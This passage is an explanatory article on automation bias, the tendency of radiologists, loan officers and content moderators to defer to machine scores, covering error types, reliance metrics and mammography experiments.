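# Automation bias in radiology, credit and content moderation: when people defer to machine verdicts

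## What is automation bias, and where do people meet machine verdicts?

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's verdict over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. Suppose a radiologist is reading screening mammograms, the breast X-rays that many countries offer to women without symptoms. Software has already scored any suspicious regions from 0 to 100. Like the commercial tool that AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes, it displays only regions that score 10 or more. One scan contains a small tumour that scored 7, so the software doesn't mark it. The radiologist examines the scan, finds nothing and clears it.

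Small tumours are easy to miss, and this radiologist might have missed this one without the software. The miss is automation bias only if the software's wrong verdict caused it, for example because the blank image led the radiologist to stop searching early or to dismiss a doubt that would otherwise have prompted further tests.

Loan officers and online content moderators are in much the same position. In each job, software trained on past cases produces a score, and a person who has seen the score (or something derived from it) makes the formal decision. That person can override the machine by deciding against its recommendation, or defer to it by adopting its verdict in place of their own. Deferring is not a fault in itself, because the machine may well be right most of the time and rejecting good advice also does damage.

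### An idea from aviation

The aviation industry brought computers into the cockpit to reduce human error. In the 1990s the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in a research programme with NASA's Ames Research Center, studied the new errors that came with the computers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, credits them with introducing the concept of automation bias. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, divides the errors into two types. People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. They make a commission error when they follow a machine's wrong advice, either without checking it against the other information they had or after checking and trusting the machine anyway. Clearing the unmarked tumour would be an omission error, while recalling a healthy woman for tests because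 of a mark on harmless tissue would be a commission error.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the system and recommended actions. The NASA report describes an experiment of this design in detail. Eighty students kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt on six and a wrong instruction on another six. A student who did not respond to an unprompted event made an omission error, and one who carried out a wrong instruction made a commission error. The students without the aid faced the same six unprompted events, so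 their misses give a baseline for inattention.

The experimenters had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map never did. The right answer was therefore always on the screen, and following the aid when the gauges contradicted it was clearly a mistake. The right answer is less clear in hospitals, in banks and on online platforms. A radiologist's evidence against the machine's verdict may be a grey patch that a colleague would read differently. A loan officer may have only an impression of a business, and it can take years to learn whether the borrower repays. Moderators apply written policies whose wording reasonable people dispute. In these settings it is harder to show that a person was biased, rather than unlucky or persuaded by decent evidence.

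Complacency is a related idea from the same field. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, noted that researchers had usually treated the two separately, and proposed one model for both. Complacency concerns how people monitor the machine, while automation bias concerns the decisions they make with it. Complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. The two overlap in the omission error, where a person who has stopped looking closely also misses what the machine missed. A radiologist shows automation bias without complacency by studying a marked region with full attention, thinking it harmless, and recalling the woman anyway because of the mark.

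People also err in the other direction. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. Overreliance means following the machine when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Neither term explains why the error happened. Alberdi and colleagues, who reviewed the literature with a focus on alerting systems, warn that a term like "over-reliance" can carry a mistaken assumption about the cause, so that the favoured remedies, such as training, address only some of the mechanisms involved.

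### Scores and thresholds

Most of these systems first produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which the verdict changes. Sensitivity is the share of true cases, such as cancers, that a program or person detects. Specificity is the share of healthy or harmless cases that the program or person correctly clears. Lowering the threshold raises sensitivity but lowers specificity, as in this invented example of 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer.

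| Threshold | Cancers flagged (of 60) | Sensitivity | Healthy women flagged (of 9,940) | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 54 | 90% | 994 | 90% |
| High | 42 | 70% | 199 | 98% |

With the high threshold, 9,759 scans are unflagged, and 18 of them contain a cancer. A radiologist who trusted every unflagged result would be right more than 99% of the time but would still miss 30% of the cancers. Flags are far less reliable, because with the low threshold only about one flagged scan in 19 contains a cancer. A radiologist therefore has to reject most flags to read the scans correctly.

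AuntMinnieEurope's *AI helps out with spotting interval breast cancers* describes the same trade-off in research on cancers that surface between two screening rounds. A setting with lower specificity can catch more of these cancers, but it also sends more scans to arbitration or more women back for tests. A threshold chosen in one place also may not suit another. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system ran in a trial deployment at 12 sites, the data differed enough from the earlier data that the threshold needed recalibrating.

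For a lender, a "true case" is a borrower who will default, and for a platform it is a post that breaks the rules. The lender cannot fill in the whole table, because applicants it turns away never get the chance to repay. Outcomes are visible only for some decisions, such as the loans it granted, and researchers call this gap "selective labels".

### Radiology: before, during or after the reading

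In many screening programmes, two radiologists read every scan. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe the German routine in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Each woman has four images taken, and two radiologists judge them independently. If either finds something suspicious, both meet with a head radiologist in a consensus conference to decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. AI can be added at several points in this routine, and where it is added determines whether anyone still forms a judgement without it.

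The most direct arrangement shows the AI's marks while the radiologist reads the scan. RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) describes one such display, which gives the whole examination a risk category from low to very high and marks suspicious regions with their scores, using diamonds for calcifications and circles for soft tissue. If this information appears as soon as the scan opens, the radiologist never sees the unmarked image and forms no independent judgement to compare with the final one. Showing the marks only on request allows a first look without them, but the radiologist's initial judgement may not be recorded. The researchers behind that display went on to study which timing works better.

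Other software shows its marks only after the radiologist has reached a verdict. Eisemann and colleagues studied one such product, Vara MG, which has a feature called the safety net. If the radiologist finds a scan unsuspicious but the software has classed it as highly suspicious, an alert appears with the location, and the radiologist must accept or reject it. Because the radiologist has already made a first judgement, any change of mind can be traced. No alert appears when the radiologist suspects something that the AI's score does not support. The first read is not completely unaided, because the software tags the least suspicious scans as "normal" in the worklist before anyone opens them. The radiologist can also infer from a missing tag that the software did not place the scan in that group. The other radiologist sees neither the tags nor the alerts unless he or she has also chosen to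 use the software, so one reading can stay independent.

Researchers sometimes use different names for these errors depending on whether the advice comes before or after the person's own decision. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which a team led by Filippo Pesapane used "automation bias" only when the advice came first. When radiologists gave up a correct first impression after seeing wrong advice, the team called it anchoring-related revision bias. Rosbach and colleagues define anchoring as giving too much weight to the first piece of information one receives. In Pesapane's second condition that would be the radiologist's own impression, so the label is imprecise. Both errors count as automation bias under the broader definition, because in both the person accepts the machine's verdict over their own judgement.

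AI can also act as one of the readers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* summarises the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, in which the software read each scan alongside two radiologists who could not see its results. Any scan it scored above a set risk threshold went to the consensus conference, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Both human readings stay independent in this design, so radiologists can defer to the software only at the conference, where they may have to discuss a scan that it alone flagged. Programmes can instead replace one of the two radiologists with AI and have humans arbitrate disagreements. That saves more work, but it leaves at most one independent human reading, and perhaps none. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the AI read first, and the human second reader judged lesions that it had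 already flagged.

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI sorted scans before any radiologist read them. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, scans with an AI score of 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans with a score of 10 went to two. The radiologists also had the AI's support while they read, so the same software both sorted the scans and advised on them. A cancer with a score of 9 gets no second reading to catch what the first radiologist missed. If radiologists know which group a scan came from, they know the AI's verdict before they see the image. Updating the software can also change how scans are sorted, even under the same rule. A newer version gave the top score to a larger share of the cancers that screening had detected.

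On paper, radiologists are freer to disregard a machine's verdict than most loan officers are. The European Society of Breast Imaging's recommendations in *ESR Essentials* (Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) treat AI as an optional aid and let radiologists overrule its findings without explaining why in the report.

### Credit: from data to decision

A credit decision starts with the application form, proof of income, existing debts and the applicant's repayment history, which usually comes from a credit bureau. A model trained on earlier loans turns these into a score, typically an estimate of how likely the applicant is to default within a given period. The lender sets one or more thresholds, often two, with approval on one side, refusal on the other and a band in between that goes to a person for review. The loan officer then receives a recommendation, which may be a number, a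 proposed interest rate or, in some German banks, a traffic-light colour. The officer accepts it or overrides it, sometimes with a superior's signature. Many small consumer loans involve no officer, so automation bias cannot arise in those decisions.

Loan officers first see the score at different points, depending on their job. An officer in a branch who has talked to the applicant and typed in the figures has probably formed an opinion before the model runs. An underwriter in a back office may open a file with the score at the top. The lender may not ask either of them for a verdict before showing the score, so any independent judgement may go unrecorded. Some models for business loans also take the officer's own rating of the firm's management as an input, so the score partly reflects the officer's opinion.

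A loan officer makes a commission error by refusing a creditworthy applicant because the credit file contains somebody else's unpaid debt. The officer makes an omission error by accepting a forged payslip because the automatic fraud check raised no warning.

### Content moderation: the queue as a verdict

On a large platform, a classifier scores posts as they go up, often separately for each policy, such as those on hate speech, nudity or violence. The platform automatically removes posts that score above a high threshold. Posts with scores in a middle range go to a review queue, which the platform may rank, for instance by likely harm or by how fast the posts are spreading. Posts with low scores stay up, and a moderator sees them only if a user complains or the platform samples them.

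A moderator sees the machine's output before reading the post. The post is in the queue because something flagged it, and the screen may also name the policy it seems to break. The moderator then decides whether to remove the post, leave it up, restrict it or pass it to a specialist. The platform gets an independent judgement only if it arranges for one, for example by mixing unflagged posts into the queue without marking them, or by having a colleague judge the same post without seeing the label.

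Most of what the classifier misses never reaches a moderator, so those misses are failures of the software and its threshold. A person can make an omission error only if they had the material in front of them. For example, a moderator makes one if they check the flagged minute of a long video, find it harmless, and approve the whole video when it contains a threat elsewhere that the classifier missed.

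Users whose posts are removed can usually appeal, and the appeal may go to a person, to another automated check, or to both in turn. If the post was removed automatically, the appeal may be the first time a person reads it, after the removal has already taken effect.

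## How can harmful deference be told apart from justified trust?

Suppose a machine gives the right verdict on 900 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, such as scans that may or may not show a tumour, and a person working alone gets 800 right. If their errors are independent, meaning that the person is no more likely to go wrong where the machine does, both are right on 720 cases and both are wrong on 20. The person therefore agrees with the machine on 740 cases without seeing its output. If each were right 95% of the time, they would agree on about 90% of cases without any influence.

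A high agreement rate is poor evidence of deference and no evidence of harm, because people who agree with an accurate machine are usually right and may have reached the verdict on their own. A somewhat better measure is the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person moves to the machine's verdict. It leaves out cases where the two agreed from the start, but it doesn't distinguish switches that correct a mistake from switches that introduce one. Raees and Papangelis, in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), reviewed 22 experiments on reliance, of which eight reported agreement and eight reported switching. They point out that neither measure shows whether the advice people took was correct.

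### Judging before and after the advice

To identify harmful deference, an experimenter has to know what the person would have decided without the machine. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) borrows a design from older research on how people take advice from each other, in which the participant judges the case, sees the advice and then judges again. The first judgement, the advice and the final judgement can each be right or wrong, which gives eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues set aside the four in which the first judgement and the advice match, because nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the machine or on themselves. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) excludes them for the same reason.

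Suppose that the person in the example now sees the machine's advice. With it, they get 873 of the machine's 900 right cases right, and 45 of its 100 wrong ones. If they never abandon a verdict that the machine has confirmed, the 260 initial disagreements divide like this:

| First judgement | Advice | Final judgement | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Positive consultation | 153 |
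| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct override | 45 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Negative consultation | 35 |

A negative consultation is a correct first judgement that the person changes to a wrong one after wrong advice. It is the clearest sign of harmful deference, because the person had the right answer and gave it up. Schemmer and colleagues' measures lead to two error rates:

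Overreliance rate = negative consultations ÷ all cases with a right first judgement and wrong advice

Under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgement and right advice

They report the complements of these rates, which they call relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance. In the example, the overreliance rate is 35 out of 80, or 44%, and the underreliance rate is 27 out of 180, or 15%.

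The person and the machine together get 918 cases right, compared with 900 for the machine alone and 800 for the person alone. But on the 100 cases the machine gets wrong, the person gets only 45 right when working with it, down from 80 alone. The person is seriously over-relying on the machine, even though the pair gets more cases right overall. The 153 corrections in other cases don't help the 35 people who lost a correct verdict.

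The choice of denominator can make the same behaviour look mild or alarming. Ten of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed took what they call the traditional view, which counts every wrong final verdict that matches wrong advice. That gives 55 out of 100 here, including 20 the person would have got wrong anyway. Dividing the 35 negative consultations by all 1,000 cases gives 3.5%.

Rosbach and colleagues used all cases as the denominator when they tested 28 pathology experts, most with more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task with AI advice two weeks later. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a cut-off for one kind of DNA test. The 560 assisted estimates included 38 negative consultations (about 7%) and 29 positive ones. Some of these changes may have been ordinary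 wavering, since an estimate near the cut-off can cross it on a second look. The AI advice did, however, bring the estimates closer to the true percentages on average.

For numerical judgements like these, researchers also use the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between their first estimate and the advice. Someone who starts at 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how much the advice influenced the person, but not whether the move brought them closer to the truth.

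Overreliance and under-reliance need separate figures because a change to the software can affect both. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that used examples made people more likely to accept correct advice but less likely to resist wrong advice. Under-reliance can be the larger problem. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 online participants to spot fake hotel reviews. Those who saw advice without explanations resisted wrong advice in 72% of cases where their first answer was right, but accepted correct advice in only 30% of cases where their first answer was wrong. The researchers had chosen reviews so that the AI was right half the time, so the participants' caution reduced their accuracy less than it would have if the AI had performed at its usual 86% accuracy.

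A drawback of this design is that asking for a first judgement may change how people treat the advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, whereas many radiologists and moderators see the machine's output before they form a view. The evidence is mixed. In an experiment on predicting whether defendants would be rearrested, Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy between people who judged first and people who saw the advice from the start. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the data in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* and suggested reconsidering that conclusion, because the best achievable scores differed between the two groups.

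The before-and-after comparison also misses harm in the cases it excludes. A radiologist who tentatively clears a scan, and would otherwise have looked again, may stop when the software clears it too. Because the recorded verdict does not change, the comparison does not count this as a negative consultation.

Most of this research also involves people with no professional stake in the task. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), which was not among those 22, instead tested 40 qualified radiographers and 54 students on X-rays of arms and hands. Participants judged each image, judged it again after seeing a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on, and later saw the AI's verdict as well. The feedback generally improved accuracy, but not when the AI was wrong.

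### When is it reasonable to defer?

A negative consultation shows that deferring did harm in a particular case, but not that the person was foolish to defer. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes between grading reliance by its outcome and by the strategy behind it. A radiologist with no particular reason to doubt a highly accurate program may sensibly follow it and still occasionally make a mistake by doing so.

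Bayes' rule gives a benchmark for the strategy. A likelihood ratio measures how much more often a verdict appears when it is true than when it is false. If the machine is 90% accurate on both diseased and healthy cases, it reports disease in 90% of the diseased cases and 10% of the healthy ones, a ratio of 9. An 80% accurate person who reports "healthy" gives a ratio of 4 in the other direction. If disease and health were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 9 to 4 that the machine is right, so it is right in 9 out of 13 such disagreements, or 69%. This matches the 180 out of 260 in the example. A person who knew only these averages should side with the machine whenever they disagreed.

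The answer depends heavily on the even starting odds. In a screening programme where 60 women in 10,000 have cancer, the same calculation gives only about a 1.3% chance of cancer when the machine flags a scan and the person clears it. When the machine clears a scan and the person flags it, the machine is right 99.7% of the time. Even a 1.3% chance might justify further tests, because missing a cancer is worse than recalling a healthy woman, so a sensible rule also has to weigh the harm from each kind of mistake.

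The calculation also assumes that the two verdicts are independent, and it fails when both rest on the same information. A radiologist and a program looking at the same image may both miss a faint tumour. If a credit score already includes the loan officer's rating of the business, that part of the officer's opinion counts twice. The next table keeps the accuracies at 90% and 80% but increases the number of cases that both get wrong.

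| Cases both get wrong | Agreement with no influence | Machine right when they disagree | Verdict right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (independent errors) | 74% | 69% | 97% |
| 60 | 82% | 78% | 93% |
| 100 | 90% | 100% | 89% |

As the overlap grows, the person's dissent becomes weaker evidence against the machine. In the last row, the person is never right when the machine is wrong, so they cannot correct its errors. Agreement also becomes less reassuring, because it often means that both have made the same mistake. Rosbach and colleagues note that when person and machine draw on the same information, it is hard to separate their influence on the final answer with statistical models.

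Averages also hide differences between cases. Suppose a radiologist feels unusually sure about a scan, and is right 95% of the time when that sure. Their likelihood ratio is 19, against the machine's 9, so if both answers were equally likely beforehand, the machine is right in only 32% of such disagreements. On a borderline case where the machine is right just 60% of the time, its ratio drops to 1.5, and the radiologist's judgement should prevail even at their ordinary 80% accuracy. This calculation works only if stated confidence matches the real success rate, for both the person and the machine. How far radiologists actually update their beliefs this way is a separate question.

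The pair in the example must have drawn on such differences, because following the machine every time would have scored only 900. To measure how well people do this, Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the probability that a person follows the machine when the two disagree. They compare it with the level that a perfectly rational person would choose given the same information. People over-rely on the machine if they are above that level and under-rely if they are below it.

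Guo and colleagues then divide the lost performance into two parts. In the example, someone who always picked the better of the two verdicts would score 980, since both are wrong on the other 20 cases. The actual person scores 918, which is 62 lower. They follow the machine in 188 of the 260 disagreements, eight more than the ideal 180. The best possible score with exactly 188 such choices is 972, so following the machine too often accounts for 8 of the 62 lost cases, which the researchers call reliance loss. The other 54 come from following it on the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Telling this person to trust the machine less would therefore barely help, because they mainly need a better way of recognising when it is wrong.

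The 980 is a ceiling that assumes each case contains enough information to determine which verdict is right. If the cases contained no such information, the rational policy would be to always follow the machine, and all 72 of the person's refusals would count as under-reliance, including the 45 that turned out well. Guo and colleagues therefore also calculate a more cautious benchmark by grouping similar cases.

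Guo and colleagues used their method to reanalyze an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that the AI's explanations failed to improve results because they encouraged overreliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow the AI somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its answers to accept.

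### When the machine influences the "truth"

All of these measures require a reference standard, a set of answers that the researchers treat as correct. Sometimes those answers come from people who have seen the machine's output. If the pair's 1,000 final verdicts became the reference standard in the example, the machine would appear to be right on 928 cases instead of 900. The 35 negative consultations would no longer count as errors, because the machine's wrong verdicts in those cases would match the new standard.

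*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) demonstrated this drift with 410 online workers, who assigned themes to quotations from community conversations. The main set had 200 quotations about health and vaccine decisions in New York. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it. The researchers scored GPT-4's labels with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards correct labels and penalises wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people working alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its own labels were the same. One theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 quotations to 19 when people saw the suggestions.

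The task was subjective, so the assisted labels were not necessarily worse, but they could no longer serve as an independent test of GPT-4. Other work suggests that drift varies with the task. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), people labelling ambiguous videos accepted only 24% of the AI's suggested segments unchanged, though they may still have used its suggestions as a starting point. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found a weak tendency for annotators to save effort by reporting fewer of the AI's errors.

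A reference standard labelled without AI help can still favour an AI that learned from the same source. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) tested how much this matters in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*. They asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart and in random order. In the AI session, the students gave one diagnosis before seeing the AI's verdict and another afterwards. The AI had been trained on labels from a public repository, and the researchers chose the images so that its verdicts matched those labels on 35 of the 50.

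They then scored the same decisions twice, once against the repository's labels and once against the grades of a panel of one radiologist and two trainees, who had seen neither the labels nor the AI's verdicts. The panel judged 23 of the 50 images indeterminate, and the main analysis excluded them.

| | Repository labels (50 images) | Panel grades (27 clear images) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 60.4% | 78.4% |
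| Accuracy with AI | 65.3% | 80.8% |
| Wrong first judgements corrected after advice | 184 | 61 |
| Right first judgements spoiled after advice | 59 | 40 |
| Decisions that matched wrong advice | 15.6% | 7.8% |

Students clearly did better with the AI when their answers were scored against the repository's labels, and it corrected three judgements for each one it spoiled. When the panel's grades were used instead, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance in the main analysis, and the ratio of corrected to spoiled judgements fell to about three to two. Much of the difference arose because the second scoring left out 23 images that the panel could not place. The AI's apparent benefit was concentrated on those images, where it steered students towards the repository's label.

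Even the type of overreliance depended on how the researchers classified those images. Most of it consisted of accepting false alarms when they counted all the images as healthy, but all of it consisted of accepting missed cases when they counted them all as diseased.

This experiment did not test whether experts' labels drift towards an AI's, since the annotators were students and the panel worked without AI. It also did not establish that the panel was right and the repository wrong. The panel members often disagreed before they conferred, with an agreement score of 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and they tended to give higher grades than the repository. In radiology, a biopsy or a later scan can sometimes settle such a dispute, whereas selective labels limit what lenders can check.

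## What do radiologists do when the AI suggestion is wrong?

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms without AI, then read the same 60 six weeks later with Lunit's commercial software, the tool described earlier that marks only regions scoring 10 or more. Cameras tracked their gaze. Biopsies and three years of follow-up established the correct answers. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the software got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked harmless tissue in 14 of the 20 healthy women.

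On the 14 cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when they used it. A typical reader found ten of these cancers alone but only five or six with the software. Some press reports misstated this drop of 32 percentage points. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, wrote that sensitivity was "32 percent higher" without AI, but 71% is 82% higher than 39%.

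On the 14 false alarms, the readers' median specificity rose from 21% without the software to 39% with it, or from three healthy women correctly cleared to five or six. They still recalled most of these women.

The changes in gaze were much smaller. On the missed cancers, readers fixated (held their gaze on one spot) 0.44 times a second with the software and 0.47 times without it, a difference of less than one fixation over a 25-second reading. Fixations also shortened slightly, from 0.56 seconds to 0.54 with the software. Taib and colleagues' abstract attributes the shorter fixations to the false alarms, while AuntMinnie attributes them to the missed cancers. Gaze did not change on scans where the software was right.

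Taib told Hall that readers searched less when the software failed to highlight the correct area, and missed lesions as a result. But a 6% drop in the rate of fixations can hardly explain the loss of nearly half the detections, unless the missing fixations were the ones that would have landed on the tumours. Some readers probably looked at the tumour and decided it was harmless because the software had not marked it. Averages for whole scans cannot show whether a reader never looked at a tumour or saw it and dismissed it.

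### Did the software cause the change?

All ten readers worked without AI first and with it second, so anything else that changed over those six weeks could have affected the results. Practice and memory probably do not explain them, since both should have helped readers find more cancers the second time. A more serious possibility is that readers generally became more reluctant to recall women, which would lead them to miss more cancers and clear more healthy women. Both main results fit that pattern. If half the readers had started with AI, the researchers could have separated this change from the effect of the software. The gaze data are slight evidence against a general change, because it should also have shown up on scans where the software was right.

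The mix of cases was also far from ordinary screening, since two-thirds of the women had cancer and the software was wrong on 28 of the 60 scans. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* suggests that radiologists may unconsciously change how readily they recall women when a reading list contains more cancers than usual. This may help explain why the readers, working alone, cleared only three of the 14 healthy women whose scans the software had wrongly marked. Such a change cannot by itself explain a difference between the rounds, because both used the same list.

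The readers knew mammography well but had little experience with AI, and they used only one product. Their inexperience could have affected the results in either direction, since new users might be unusually impressed by the software or unusually wary of it. Paola Clauser, a radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna who wrote an accompanying editorial, worried more about readers who have grown used to good software. In a passage that Hall quotes, she warned that even experienced radiologists might then overlook a change in its performance after an update.

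### Why would a false alarm help?

The software's threshold may explain the rise in specificity. The analysis counted a region scoring 35 out of 100 as a false alarm if the woman was healthy, but a reader may find that score mildly reassuring. AuntMinnie reproduces one such scan, with two marks of 35 on the left breast and one of 10 on the right. Six of the ten readers wrongly wanted to recall this woman when they read the scan without the software, but only two did when they could see its marks and scores.

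If low scores reassured the readers, they were deferring to the software on both groups of scans. A low score or a missing mark made them less likely to recall a woman, which was correct for the healthy women but not for those with cancer. Readers may also have dismissed their own suspicions about areas the software had left unmarked. Hall concludes, more optimistically, that radiologists' scepticism towards AI flags is reasonably well calibrated, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that readers still recalled about 60% of these healthy women.

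Low scores also seemed to reassure radiologists in another eye-tracking experiment, reported by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025). Twelve radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, with and without the AI display of diamonds and circles described earlier. Gommers told DOTmed, a trade publication, that low scores appeared to let the radiologists move faster through normal cases, while higher scores prompted more scrutiny.

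In that experiment the AI improved the radiologists' overall performance, measured by the AUC, the probability that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy scan. Hall (2025) reports a gain of 4 percent. The radiologists became better at ranking scans by suspicion, but there was no measurable difference in sensitivity (the share of cancers they recalled), specificity (the share of healthy women they cleared) or reading time. They also spent more time looking at the regions that contained lesions.

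These results are compatible with those of Taib and colleagues. A correctly placed mark helps a reader notice a tumour, and an average over all scans includes many such marks. Taib and colleagues looked separately at the scans where the software was wrong, so their figures show how much harm its errors did, but not whether readers would do better without it. Filippo Pesapane's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, in AuntMinnieEurope, discusses their experiment alongside another, published within days of it, in which AI raised the number of cancers that general radiologists detected.

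### Older software and planted errors

Researchers had seen the same problem twenty years earlier with computer-aided detection (CAD), older software that placed marks on mammograms. After a British trial of CAD, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 readers 60 cases along with the software's output (*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, 2004). Half the cases were cancers, and the software's output was wrong for half of those. The results were unexpected, so the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without CAD. Average sensitivity was lower in the group with CAD, and the gap was widest on cancers that the software had not marked correctly.

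In this design, each reader saw the cases once, so the order of rounds could not affect the results. But the two groups may have differed in skill, a problem Taib and colleagues avoided by comparing each reader with themselves. Because the two experiments are open to different objections, their agreement on missed cancers is more convincing than either result alone.

CAD can also make some decisions worse even when a study finds no average effect. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. A standard analysis had found no net effect on detection. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the new analysis found both gains and losses, which depended on the reader's sensitivity and the case's difficulty.

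In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) chose which suggestions would be wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from clearly normal or harmless findings to probable cancer. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

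| Radiologists' experience | Correct category after a right suggestion | Correct category after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are larger than those in the NHS experiment, but they measure something different. The radiologists always had a suggestion, so nobody knows how often they would have chosen the correct category alone. The first column includes any help from correct suggestions, so the gap between the columns overstates the damage from wrong ones. A wrong category is also a milder error than a missed cancer, since neighbouring categories can lead to the same decision. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* adds that the AI was simulated and the error rate was high, and warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

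Pesapane's team instead altered the output of a real system. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms, and the team moved the AI's recommendation by one category for 30% of the mammograms without telling the radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope reports that when the radiologists saw the advice first, they followed it in 65 of 180 altered cases (36%). When they saw it after their own reading, they gave up a correct first impression in 61 of 180 (34%).

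The second figure is stronger evidence of harm because it counts negative consultations. Some of the 65 might have been one category off even without advice. But the two rates are close, which gives little reason to think that forming a judgement first is enough to protect it. Half the women in this set had cancer, and the AI was wrong much more often than a deployed system would be, so the team presents its results as a demonstration of vulnerability under controlled conditions.

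Radiologists may also change a verdict because they took a second look at the image. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists explained why they changed a category after seeing AI output. Their answers divided fairly evenly between noticing something they had overlooked, trusting the AI over their first judgement, and other or unclear reasons. When only their confidence changed, trust in the AI was the main reason.

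### When radiologists overrule the AI

When in doubt, radiologists do not always accept the software's suggestion. In the experiment *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, four radiologists acted as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The first reading came at random from either the AI or one of five other radiologists. The second reader saw the first reader's marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add more. All marks were identical boxes, and the researchers revealed in only half the cases whether a person or the AI had made them.

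When the first reading was wrong, the odds that the second reader would correct it were about twice as high if it came from the AI. The difference came mainly from false alarms, which are marks on harmless tissue. For these errors, at least, the result is the opposite of what one would expect from automation bias. The second readers had seen figures on the AI's accuracy and a summary of its common mistakes, which may have made them more critical. They corrected 19.1% of first-reader errors when they knew who had made the first reading and 13.6% when they did not.

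The second readers also dismissed 13 cancers that the AI had correctly marked, but none that a human first reader had marked. The dismissed cancers tended to be small masses or subtle asymmetries. Overall, the AI-first readings were less accurate than the human-first readings (80.8% against 85.0%) because the AI raised more false alarms and the second readers did not remove enough of them.

### Brain scans and chest X-rays

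Radiologists had more trouble rejecting marks on harmless tissue in an experiment on brain scans. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, asked nine radiologists to look for aneurysms, weak, bulging spots in an artery that can burst. Each read 20 scans twice, at least four weeks apart. In each session they read one set of scans with AI and the other without, so that a general change between sessions would not be mistaken for an effect of the software. Half the scans contained at least one false mark, typically on a harmless loop or branch of a vessel.

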